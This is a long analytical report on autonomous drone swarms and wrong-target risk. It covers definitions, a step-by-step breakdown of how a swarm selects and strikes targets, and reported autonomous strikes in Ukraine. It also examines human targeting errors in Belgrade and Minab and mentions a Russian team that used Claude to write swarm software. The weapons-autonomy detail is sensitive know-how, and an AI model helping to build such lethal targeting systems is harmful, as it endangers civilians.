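# Autonomous drone swarms and the risk of striking the wrong target

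## What an autonomous swarm is and how it picks a target

An autonomous drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that exchange information in flight, adjust their behaviour to one another, and can search for targets and attack them without a pilot for each aircraft. Armies want swarms largely because they need fewer people than ordinary drones and depend less on a good radio link. In Ukraine, a strike by one small drone typically occupies three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and jamming can cut the link they all depend on. But using a swarm also leaves fewer people in a position to notice that a drone is heading for the wrong target.

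In an invented example, a reconnaissance drone films six enemy armoured vehicles in a wood near a village. Twenty minutes later, a brigade commander launches twelve drones to destroy them: four scouts with cameras and eight attack drones with warheads. Tractors and a combine harvester are working on the farmland between the wood and the village, and the commander's own side has vehicles a few kilometres to the west.

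### Swarms and mass attacks

Specialists use "swarm" more narrowly than journalists, who apply it to almost any large drone attack. In *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, Kallenborn (2020) required that the drones pursue a shared objective and autonomously change their behaviour based on communication with one another. Drones miles apart belong to one swarm if they share information that affects what the others do. They can also be of different types, and some may carry sensors or weapons while others relay messages or serve as dummies to draw fire. Kallenborn contrasted swarms with "drones en masse", where people coordinate all the aircraft, either live or by programming their behaviour beforehand.

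The best-known mass attacks of the war in Ukraine are not swarms by that test. Russia launches hundreds of Shahed drones at a time, long-range aircraft that destroy themselves on impact. Each generally follows its assigned route, as Artem Veselov pointed out in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026). No public evidence shows them dividing targets among themselves or regrouping after losses. Veselov also described a middle case, in which drones follow synchronised plans without communicating. These drones can look just like a swarm from the ground, but all their coordination took place before launch.

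The distinction matters because it determines how many drones a single mistake can affect. If one Shahed has the wrong coordinates, it hits the wrong building, but the next one still flies to its own target. In a swarm, one scout's mistaken report can redirect all eight attack drones. The messages between drones can also correct a mistake, if a second scout passes over the spot and reports something different. But an enemy can jam those messages, a weakness that drones en masse don't have because they don't communicate with each other.

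A newer Ukrainian system comes closer to being a swarm. In November, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine described in *Multi-drone control* (2026) how one operator can now handle a group of drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates routes that keep the aircraft from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click in a single interface and flies by hand only in the final minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, among the first units to use the system regularly, uses it for cargo and doubled its deliveries within a month. But the ministry does not describe any drone changing its plan because of what another drone has found. A central program plans the flights, and a person is in control during the final minutes, when an armed swarm would choose its target.

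### Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

A swarm is a group of drones that work together, and it could still wait for a person's approval before every attack. A single drone can be fully autonomous, meaning that it needs no such approval. Israel's Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

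The usual definition of an autonomous weapon follows the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the American forces. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states hold some version of it. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the U.S. Congress, still recorded no agreed definition in international forums. Lundgren and Wood, writing in November, report that a UN expert group produced one at its 2026 meetings. It covers only *lethal* autonomous weapons and otherwise stays close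 to the American wording.

Weapons are commonly described by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each attack. A human on the loop can stop an attack, which otherwise goes ahead. If the human is out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement. The Pentagon also counts weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous, since they can attack without further human input.

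The official definition of a human "in the loop" doesn't require anyone to check the target just before the strike. The Congressional Research Service equates "in the loop" with what the Pentagon calls a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The operator can make that selection before launch. The group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a particular model of tank. So if a commander sends the swarm against "the six vehicles in the wood", the Pentagon could class it as semi-autonomous even though nobody looks at those vehicles again before the strike. If the order is to attack "any armoured vehicle in this square", the same drones with the same software are an autonomous weapon.

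Operating rules can also move a weapon the other way, toward more human control. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive described in a 2023 interview an operator who makes the final call on each target, according to Just Security. Officials also blur the terms. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive actually requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard, and US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons.

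### The drone or the software that commands it

These definitions fit a single missile better than a swarm. In the commander's swarm, a scout finds a vehicle, a program compares the scouts' reports and picks a drone to strike it, and that drone may do little more than fly to the coordinates it receives. It is therefore not obvious which part of the swarm is the weapon that "selects" the target.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, who wrote the CSIS paper, propose extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any agent that selects and engages targets by itself, "whether embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one". They object that people still apply the directive to things that fly, which leaves the layer where the lethal choice occurs outside testing and accountability. But they also want the United States to start experimenting with autonomy at once and to build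 such command software fast.

Just Security made the opposing case in July 2026, after the White House had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. It argued for clearer definitions instead of an overhaul, saying the Pentagon should specify how tightly an operator has to bound a target group and where software that plans operations fits. The two positions overlap, since Just Security accepts that weapons may become parts of a larger connected mesh and that this would strain any definition centred on a single weapon. Lundgren and Wood, by contrast, think the standard definition is already too broad because it covers landmines, missile interceptors and conceivably a chatbot that picks foreign civilians to message. They prefer a minimal base definition to which users add details relevant to their purpose, such as which functions are autonomous, whether the weapon targets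 people or objects, and whether it operates in a swarm.

On the question of wrong targets, CSIS has the stronger engineering argument, because a reviewer who examined each drone alone could find nothing wrong and miss a fault in the program that merges their reports. But Bondar and Mande also argue that the directive should cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a program that only suggests where to send a reconnaissance flight. Assessing the system function by function, as Lundgren and Wood recommend, would still cover the command software without stretching the word "weapon" so far.

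### Seven steps from order to strike

An attack by a swarm can be divided into seven steps: order, search area, detection, classification, merging of reports, assignment of drones, and attack. These suit a swarm better than the functions military planners already use, which are find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The planners' list leaves out the initial order and doesn't separately list merging reports and assigning drones, the steps that distinguish a swarm.

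The commander's order has to become a target description, meaning the features, classes of object and area that define what the swarm may attack. The coordination software, which turns orders into tasks, cannot work with "destroy the column that shelled us this morning". It needs something like "tracked armoured vehicles, inside this square, before 15:00". A good deal is lost in the translation, including the commander's unspoken assumption that any armour near the village belongs to the enemy. The error at this stage is a wrong order, which means that the intelligence behind it is false or stale, or that the description covers things the commander never meant.

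Next the software divides the square into strips and gives one to each scout. The scouts will search the right ground only if they are where their navigation systems place them. A drone that has lost GPS can estimate its position by matching the ground below to a stored map or by adding up its movements since the last known point, but the second method accumulates small errors. A scout can then drift over the village while its log still shows the wood. The swarm can also search the wrong place with every instrument working perfectly if someone typed a wrong digit into the boundary before launch.

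Detection begins when a scout's camera sends images to the recognition software, which marks regions that may contain an object of interest and gives each a score. Engineers set a threshold beforehand, and the software reports only the regions that score above it. If the threshold is low, the software reports sheds and shadows as vehicles. Raising it prevents many of these false alarms but also causes the software to miss tanks under camouflage nets.

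After the software detects a vehicle, it has to classify it, though many programs do both in a single pass. It can choose only among the categories its developers trained it on. If those are tank, personnel carrier and truck, it will label a combine harvester as one of the three or, if every score is low, not report it at all. Identifying which side a vehicle belongs to is even harder, because opposing armies sometimes drive the same models. Wrong recognition includes both detecting a vehicle where there is only a shadow and classifying a harvester as a tank.

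The scouts' reports are then pooled. A computer on the ground may collect them, or the drones may exchange messages until they all hold the same list, which engineers call consensus. Suppose two scouts report an armoured vehicle at points forty metres apart. The software must determine whether there is one vehicle or two. If it matches both reports to one vehicle, it may treat the second as confirmation and raise the score. This is sound as long as the scouts' errors are independent. But two copies of one program, fed similar images of the same harvester, are likely to make the same mistake, and the swarm then shares a wrong identification with a higher score than either scout gave it.

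The coordination software assigns attack drones to the listed targets based on distance, remaining battery and the chance of destroying each target. If a single drone succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the attempts are independent, two drones leave the target intact in 16 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.4) and three in about 6 per cent, so a program set to achieve 90 per cent certainty sends three. Unless the designers also include the chance that the list is wrong, the program sends three drones to attack the harvester listed as a tank, just as it would for a real tank. Software that divides work among drones in this way already exists. Militarnyi reports that with Styx, from the Ukrainian company Swarmer, an operator defines the mission and target area, and the drones can divide scouting and strike roles and adjust to losses without a separate command for every decision.

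In the last step, an attack drone flies to the reported position, locks on to a vehicle there with its own camera, and dives. This is the last chance to catch an earlier mistake. With a human in the loop, someone looks at an image and approves or refuses the strike. With a human on the loop, the strike goes ahead unless a supervisor notices the mistake and reacts before impact. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes "last mile" autonomy, which lets a drone complete its attack after jamming has cut the operator's link, so a swarm that took off with a supervisor may arrive without one. The swarm may then strike the wrong target even if nothing new goes wrong at this step, because no one can stop an earlier mistake. The paper raises two further concerns about swarms: how armed drones behave after losing contact with the rest, and whether people can follow a swarm's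 "reasoning" well enough to oversee it as it happens.

### What counts as a wrong target

A wrong target is any person or object struck that the commander did not intend or was not entitled to strike. Near the village, that could be a farmer's harvester, the clinic, one of the commander's own recovery vehicles, or an enemy supply truck hit in place of a tank. The nearest official term is "unintended engagement", which the U.S. Department of Defense defines as using force on people or things that the commander or operator had not meant to target. That definition depends on intention, so it fits badly when a commander deliberately orders an attack on a protected site; the words "not entitled" cover that case. The official term also includes excessive harm to bystanders. If fragments injure someone beside a correctly chosen tank, that is a different kind of error, made in weighing the attack's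 likely harm rather than in choosing its target.

A swarm can strike the wrong target even when every component works as specified. Suppose the six vehicles drive off during the twenty minutes before launch, and a tracked armoured ambulance enters the wood to collect the wounded they left behind. The scouts report its position accurately, the software correctly classifies it as a tracked armoured vehicle inside the square, the reports agree, and three drones destroy it. The laws of war protect medical vehicles, but the target description contained no exception for vehicles marked with a red cross.

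The Pentagon's definition of failure could include such a case. It covers any inability of a system "to perform as intended or designed", and lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the causes. The directive allows some risk of such strikes, provided their probability and consequences fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job.

Sometimes even the commander's intention doesn't settle what a swarm may attack. Just Security describes a swarm sent after a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance had spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The order named a formation that no longer exists, and the Pentagon's definitions don't make clear whether the swarm may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. It is also unclear whether the commander who approved the original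 target would be responsible if one of those attacks broke the laws of war.

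## What autonomous drones have done in combat so far

So far, no public report proves that a swarm of armed drones has found targets, shared them and struck in combat without anyone's approval. Drones have reportedly chosen their own targets in several attacks, but most of these accounts come from one side of a war, and some come from a single person.

### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The most explicit account of drones killing people on their own concerns a Ukrainian test in about mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described it to New Scientist at a press event that the Ukrainian Embassy hosted in London. Ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, according to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*. There they switched to what Kokhanovskyy called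 "Terminator mode", in which the onboard software found and attacked targets by itself. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." The operators had no link to the drones and no video.

The Ukrainians later inspected the area with piloted drones and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". *Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the same result as two Russian soldiers killed. The published accounts contain no other details about the victims.

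The inspection could not have established much more than that. A drone that arrives after an attack can film bodies and a damaged truck, but not the moment of impact. Artillery and piloted drones were constantly killing people around Chasiv Yar, so a body on the ground might have had nothing to do with the test, and no account mentions earlier footage for comparison. The inspectors also could not easily have told whether a dead soldier had been trying to surrender, which would have made him a wrong target under the laws of war. If each successful drone hit one soldier or the truck, about seven of the ten are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, found nothing, or dived at a target that another drone had already destroyed. In *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the researcher Gerald Mako warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave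 no operator logs or video feeds, which makes it hard for investigators to check whether an attack was lawful.

The order also means that we can learn almost nothing from the test about how well the software recognised soldiers, even if everyone it killed was one. New Scientist's source described drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). With a target description that broad, the software hardly needed to tell one kind of person or vehicle from another. A medic or a farmer in the area would have been a wrong target, because no commander is entitled to attack them, but a drone that killed one would have been following its instructions.

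All of this rests on Kokhanovskyy's word. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it unlikely to do so, since Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, since he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. Still, a manufacturer has little obvious reason to invent a breach of his own country's rules at an event held by its embassy. SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but by mid-2024 Russia was doing most of the attacking around Chasiv Yar, so either the date or the setting may be wrong. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), a machine-written summary in the OECD's incident register, goes further than the evidence by calling the test the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems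 causing human deaths in combat.

Mako calls the ten drones a "small swarm", but no account describes them exchanging messages, which Kallenborn's definition requires. Kokhanovskyy's statement that there was "no connection to the drone at all" seems to refer to the operators' connection, though it could also rule out radio contact between the drones. On the available evidence, these were ten separate autonomous weapons that took off on the same mission, so one drone's false report could not have redirected the other nine. But all ten probably ran the same software, and so shared any flaw in it.

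Similar reports came before Kokhanovskyy's account. In 2021, a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons including the Turkish Kargu-2, a small attack drone. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 that had chosen its own target, so its report is weak evidence of autonomous killing. Also in 2021, New Scientist reported that Israel had used a drone swarm in Gaza that May to locate, identify and attack Hamas militants. The drones reportedly worked together, but the public accounts are weak evidence that the swarm was autonomous because they left unclear how much the drones decided and whether people approved each strike.

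### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone, which looks much like a model aeroplane, flew toward a petrol station in the southeastern Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old university student, and two men. The first-hand report is Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), which draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station. Once it was close, it picked its exact target by itself, "most likely propane tanks", which its software had learned to recognise. It did not reach any tanks, and The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, relays that it failed to get round a building beside the station.

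Ukrainian officials cite several findings to argue that the Molniya drones were autonomous. The drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the report. Inside the drones, investigators found Jetson Orin modules, minicomputers from the American chip company Nvidia that cost a few hundred dollars. The module from the fatal strike was not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and that its code showed which kinds of target it had been trained to attack.

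A missing antenna rules out a pilot steering by radio, but a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The minicomputer could have served only for navigation, by comparing the ground below with the stored images. The code would show whether the drone chose targets or only found its way, but outsiders have only the Ukrainian description of it. Reporters photographed the modules in two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were Jetson Orins. But Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

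The deaths are therefore well established, as is the presence of these computers in Russian drones recovered in the city. Investigators on one side of the war reported that the fatal drone carried target-recognition code, and the claim that it was heading for a propane tank when it hit the wall is inferred from that finding. Bondar, whom Kramer interviewed, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. She said the strike would be the first documented case of such a Russian drone killing civilians. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), another machine-written register entry, already lists it as one of the first *confirmed* cases of lethal force by AI without human oversight.

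Even if the Ukrainian account is fully accurate, people chose to attack a petrol station, and the drone then failed to fly round a building. An older drone following fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at pumps and propane tanks as well as at military recruitment centres, so the attack on a civilian site was apparently deliberate. The three people were wrong targets in the sense that nobody was entitled to attack them, but there is no sign in the record that the software misidentified them.

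The drone's degree of autonomy is also debatable. Its operators had selected one particular station, and the tanks there could count as a "specific target group", in which case the Pentagon might class the weapon as semi-autonomous. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The drones Kokhanovskyy described had a broader task, reportedly searching a whole area. If none of the six or so drones was transmitting, they weren't exchanging radio messages and were probably not a swarm.

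At about the same time, a group in Russia was trying to build a real swarm. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic banned a team of likely freelancers who were using its Claude models to write the software. The project, called "DronDoc" or "Serafim", was a swarm of small exploding drones with a shared memory and coordination software designed to keep working when parts of it failed. A small language model on board would decide whether to attack, observe or return to base. It could select targets, including a class called "person", and order detonation without human approval. The team trained its recognition software on Ukrainian combat footage and put Russian systems on a list of things not to attack. It sorted targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and the report mentions no category for civilians.

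The team got as far as running simulations and loading code onto circuit boards. Anthropic does not report a flight in combat, and its account does not link the team to the Molniya drones. A connection is also unlikely because the team began this work in mid-May 2026, and Ukraine says Russia was already testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia that month. Anthropic judged that the developers were not a Russian state entity, and it could not verify their claims of funding from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies. The case is good evidence that a small team wanted such a swarm and could write much of its software, but it provides no evidence of what autonomous drones have done in combat.

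### The V2U and the strikes on Kyiv

Evidence about Russia's V2U strike drone is even weaker. In *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, an article for the Russian state outlet RT, Skubey (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, has named the V2U and a new version of the Molniya as autonomous, AI-controlled drones already in Russian service. Beskrestnov added that Russian systems can recognise a soldier by the weapon he carries and that Ukraine does not yet use such technology on a large scale. RT has reason to publicise a Ukrainian official's claim that Russia is ahead, and an official who wants his own side to catch up may also have reason to describe the enemy's drones as advanced.

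*Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, describes a more modest role for the V2U's computer. It quotes a commentator who likens the V2U's Nvidia-based vision system to a self-guiding warhead used for "terminal targeting". That could mean that a person picks the target and the drone only tracks it during the final approach, rather than searching an area alone. Neither article describes a particular V2U attack, so they don't show who was hit, whether a person had chosen the target, or whether the drones were in contact with each other.

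The attacks on Kyiv in early December are much better documented as events. On 2 December 2026, a jet-powered Russian drone struck a car park beside the National Opera. The strike burned more than a dozen cars, broke windows and doors during a ballet rehearsal, and damaged the German embassy opposite. These details come from *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (Skuratov, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report that Russia is increasingly attacking Kyiv with drones that use AI to detect targets. The next day, a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in a residential district and killed at least four people.

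Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relies on a study by the Ukrainian technology news site AIN and Molfar, an open-source investigation agency, and likewise reports that the drones of 2 December had autonomous guidance. "Autonomous guidance" covers two abilities. Kryzhanivska writes that Russia has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, and that some designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. A drone with only the first ability flies itself to a place a person chose. None of the accounts of the opera strike establishes which kind of drone hit the car park, or what it was aiming at.

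The damage doesn't show why the drone of 2 December hit where it did either, because the burnt cars would look the same whatever the cause. The drone may have been aimed at something nearby. In early September, another drone had hit a building of Ukraine's security service 300 metres from the opera house, and the military analyst Rob Lee, whom Skuratov cites, sees the growing number of strikes on central Kyiv as a sign that Moscow is more willing to take risks. The drone of 2 December may also have lost its way through jamming. According to Beskrestnov in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (Stanovych, 2026), these drones then strike wherever they happen to be. Or its software may have picked out the wrong object.

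A person may also have been steering some of the drones over Kyiv. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reported in October that Russia was fitting long-range drones with cameras and mesh networks, in which each aircraft relays radio signals for the others. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia May Be Running Secret Mesh Relays Inside Kyiv*, a Ukrainian adviser suspects that one to three hidden relay stations in the city help guide them. If so, a drone that appears to be hunting for a target may have a pilot watching its video from far away. These drones communicate, unlike the ones in Zaporizhzhia, but neither report shows them dividing up targets or adjusting their plans to one another.

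No published casualty count separates the victims of drones that chose their own targets from everyone else. *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine* (Shandra, 2026) gives a single total for 2 December. *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day* (Rannou, 2026) covers the whole country and part of the day before. Skuratov reports that a cruise missile killed six people at a bus station in Kharkiv on 2 December.

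Some analysts think the attacks were a test. Kryzhanivska cites Ivan Luzghin, who estimates that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Luzghin argues that Russia was calibrating cameras and software for the final approach and using residents' videos to see what the drones had hit. He lists terrorising the city as a second purpose. Either purpose would explain why Russia attacked by day, when its drones are easier to shoot down.

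### Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy

Experts disagree about whether any army has put fully autonomous drones into service, and the CSIS paper by Bondar and Mande can be quoted in support of either side. It says that no one has fielded full autonomy end to end, but also that Russia is fielding it. The statements are consistent if "end to end" means a complete system that routinely searches, decides and strikes, while "is fielding" refers to early use of drones that can do some of this.

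Other sources are similarly divided. Beskrestnov says the Russian army already has autonomous drones. Meduza reports that machine vision has so far been used at scale only to lock on to a target an operator has already chosen, and that Russia and Ukraine are both experimenting with drones that choose their own targets. Ukraine is running its own trials in Crimea, with no reported deaths. The evidence fits Meduza's description better. Kokhanovskyy described a one-off test, Kramer called the system in Zaporizhzhia experimental, and the reports on Kyiv do not identify which drones, if any, chose their own targets. Russia may well be using autonomous target selection more often than this evidence shows, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if its drones send no signals and destroy themselves on impact.

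### No count of missions

The rate at which autonomous drones strike the wrong target can't be calculated, because neither the number of wrong strikes nor the number of attacks in which the drones chose their own targets is public. If the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was the only one that hit anyone it shouldn't have, the rate of fatal failures would be one in thirty flights if Russia had launched thirty such drones, and one in three thousand if it had launched three thousand. Nothing in the published evidence favours one figure over the other.

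The test near Bakhmut involved ten drones, and nobody knows what most of them did. Even if all ten had attacked the right targets, ten is too few to be reassuring. If each drone had a one-in-five chance of choosing wrongly, independently of the others, about 11 per cent of such tests would still produce no mistakes (0.8¹⁰). A clean result would mean even less if the drones shared a software flaw, because the flaw might appear only in a village or in snow.

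More news reports wouldn't fill the gap. Journalists and incident registers record attacks that someone noticed, and people are more likely to notice a student killed in a city than a drone that dives into an empty field. Armies keep successful missions secret, though manufacturers may publicise them to sell drones. Investigators learn most from drones that fail to explode, which are unlikely to be typical. Broader casualty statistics don't help either. UN monitors counted 372 civilians killed in October 2026 in territory under Kyiv's control, twice as many as in October 2025, but that total covers the war as a whole and doesn't show how each weapon found its target.

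The lack of an error rate also leaves the main argument about these weapons unresolved. Opponents told Kramer that drones without human oversight may be more prone to mistakes, such as failing to tell civilians from combatants. Some experts answered that a weapon that can detect what it is about to hit is safer than an artillery shell, which cannot. Both could be right, since opponents are comparing the drone with a human pilot and the experts are comparing it with a shell. Testing either claim would require records of comparable attacks by each kind of weapon, including what was hit and what the attacker meant to hit. An army could easily count its launches, but if a drone sends back no video, the army may not know what it struck.

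## Wrong orders and wrong places

Little is public about how autonomous drones make mistakes, but the United States has explained in detail how one of its precision strikes hit the wrong building. People made that mistake while choosing and locating the target, long before any weapon was in the air. A swarm depends on the same preparation, so it can follow its instructions perfectly and still destroy a clinic if its order or map is wrong.

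### The embassy in Belgrade

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The bombs hit the building the crew had aimed at, which they believed was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The real headquarters was about 300 metres away.

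Two official accounts describe what went wrong. The State Department's *STATE DEPT. REPORT ON ACCIDENTAL BOMBING OF CHINESE EMBASSY* is the explanation Under Secretary Thomas Pickering gave in Beijing in June 1999. The CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* is the testimony its director, George Tenet, gave to Congress a month later.

The CIA had proposed the target and knew its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the bombs needed coordinates. Officers consulted maps from 1989, 1996 and 1997, and none showed the procurement agency or the embassy's current site. So an intelligence officer in Washington estimated the position from the known addresses of two hotels and a party headquarters about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and carried the house numbers along them, wrongly assuming that parallel streets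 in Belgrade used the same numbering. The army teaches this technique for finding an approximate location in the field, but according to both accounts it is unsuitable for aiming bombs.

The CIA reviewed the proposal at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file contained no warning that the location was an estimate, so reviewers in Europe and at the Pentagon assumed it was accurate.

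The database checks then failed for two reasons. Reviewers compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in a database, but an analyst had entered the database figures as part of the same targeting work, so the comparison could not reveal the original mistake. Staff also looked for protected buildings nearby, using records that included a "no-hit list". These records all still had the embassy's old address, which it had left in 1996 and which was some four miles away. They looked like separate sources, but the old address had spread from one to another. American officials had visited the new embassy, and its address was in the phone book. The reviewers did not check with the officials or the phone book because they had no reason to think an embassy was involved. Tenet also saw a deeper cause in the purpose of the databases, which was "to catalog targets not non-targets".

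One intelligence officer came close to stopping the attack. The officer had heard of the target by chance, remembered information placing the agency a block away, and phoned the task force in Naples on 4 May to say so. That evening the officer found supporting evidence, but left for a training course before passing it on. The officer returned on 7 May, learned that the attack was due that night, and called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Europe later said they had understood the caller to mean that the building was a legitimate target even if it wasn't the headquarters. Even the bomber's flight from Missouri did not leave enough time to correct the mistake, and a swarm that takes off twenty minutes after a reconnaissance flight leaves much less.

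China never accepted this explanation. The Independent reported that Chinese state television broadcast a 15-minute rebuttal. Both accounts of the mistake come from the government that dropped the bombs, and if the attack was deliberate, it is not evidence about targeting errors. But the explanation is specific, and it makes the CIA look so bad that it would be an odd cover story.

### The school in Minab

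The United States seems to have repeated part of this mistake on 28 February 2026, the first day of its war with Iran, when a missile destroyed a primary school in the southeastern city of Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). President Trump has publicly doubted that an American missile was responsible. But the military's first damage assessments indicated that it was, according to unnamed sources cited in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

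The school was part of the neighboring Revolutionary Guard base until a fence separated the two more than a decade ago. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the analyst recorded it in a software tool that had no link to the official target database. A US official told the Associated Press that the people preparing targets never learned that the building was a school. The no-strike list might have caught the error, but a former Pentagon official said the list was well known to be out of date.

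Cohen's sources say the databases carried warnings that the information on Iranian targets was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings because they wanted targets quickly. This has no parallel in Belgrade. Such a warning can be useful even when nobody knows what has changed at a site, since it only records how long ago someone last checked.

The Pentagon has investigated the strike, but as of mid-October it planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) attributes this to Bloomberg, which also reported that the report blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an overreliance on AI. The role of AI is hard to judge without the report. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, suggested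 roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but this is not evidence that it suggested the school. A wrong database entry would also have misled a human planner.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding the State Department dismissed as not credible. The mission also called the school "clearly identifiable", Crust News reports. If so, a drone with a camera might have been able to recognize and avoid it, which a weapon flying to stored coordinates cannot do. But someone would have had to instruct the drone not to attack if it detected signs of a school. A swarm ordered to destroy every building inside the base's old perimeter would have destroyed the school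 too.

### Descriptions that cover too much

A swarm's instructions can be dangerous even when they are based on current intelligence. TWZ's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent* describes how users of autonomous drones could set the types of target before launch, along with the "kill box" in which each drone may attack and how closely an object must match before the drone strikes.

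Suppose the commander's order becomes "armoured vehicle in this area", and nine vehicles in the wood fit that description. Six belong to the enemy column, but the crew of one has climbed out and is waving a white cloth. The seventh is a burnt-out carrier from last month's fighting. The commander's own troops captured the eighth yesterday and haven't repainted it. The ninth is an ambulance built on the same hull as the carriers. Only five of the nine are right targets, so software that attacked them all would be wrong in 44 per cent of its strikes, even if it never misidentified a vehicle. Requiring a closer match wouldn't help, because the captured carrier is the same model as the enemy's and matches perfectly.

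The usual way to narrow a description is to add a proxy, something a sensor can measure that tends to go with what the commander cares about. TWZ suggests movement, which would help a drone avoid wasting its warhead on a wreck. In the wood, requiring movement would exclude the burnt-out carrier, unless somebody was towing it. But it would also exclude the five tanks and carriers parked under the trees, and the vehicles most likely to be moving are the ambulance and the captured carrier.

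Proxies for people are even riskier. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* describes a fictional attack using technology whose makers say armies already use it. In the attack, software labels four people loading trucks as military-aged males because of their size and gait. Another program gives a man a high risk score partly because he phones soldiers and travels near a base. A soldier's brother who delivers bread might get the same score. The reported order in the Bakhmut test, to destroy anything in the area, is the extreme case because presence in the area was the only proxy.

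Neither better cameras nor more training on images can solve this problem, because a target's legal status often isn't visible. Whether the captured carrier is hostile depends on what happened yesterday. Soldiers lying beside a tank may be taking cover or may be too badly wounded to fight. The laws of war allow an attack on them only in the first case, but it may be impossible to tell the difference from above.

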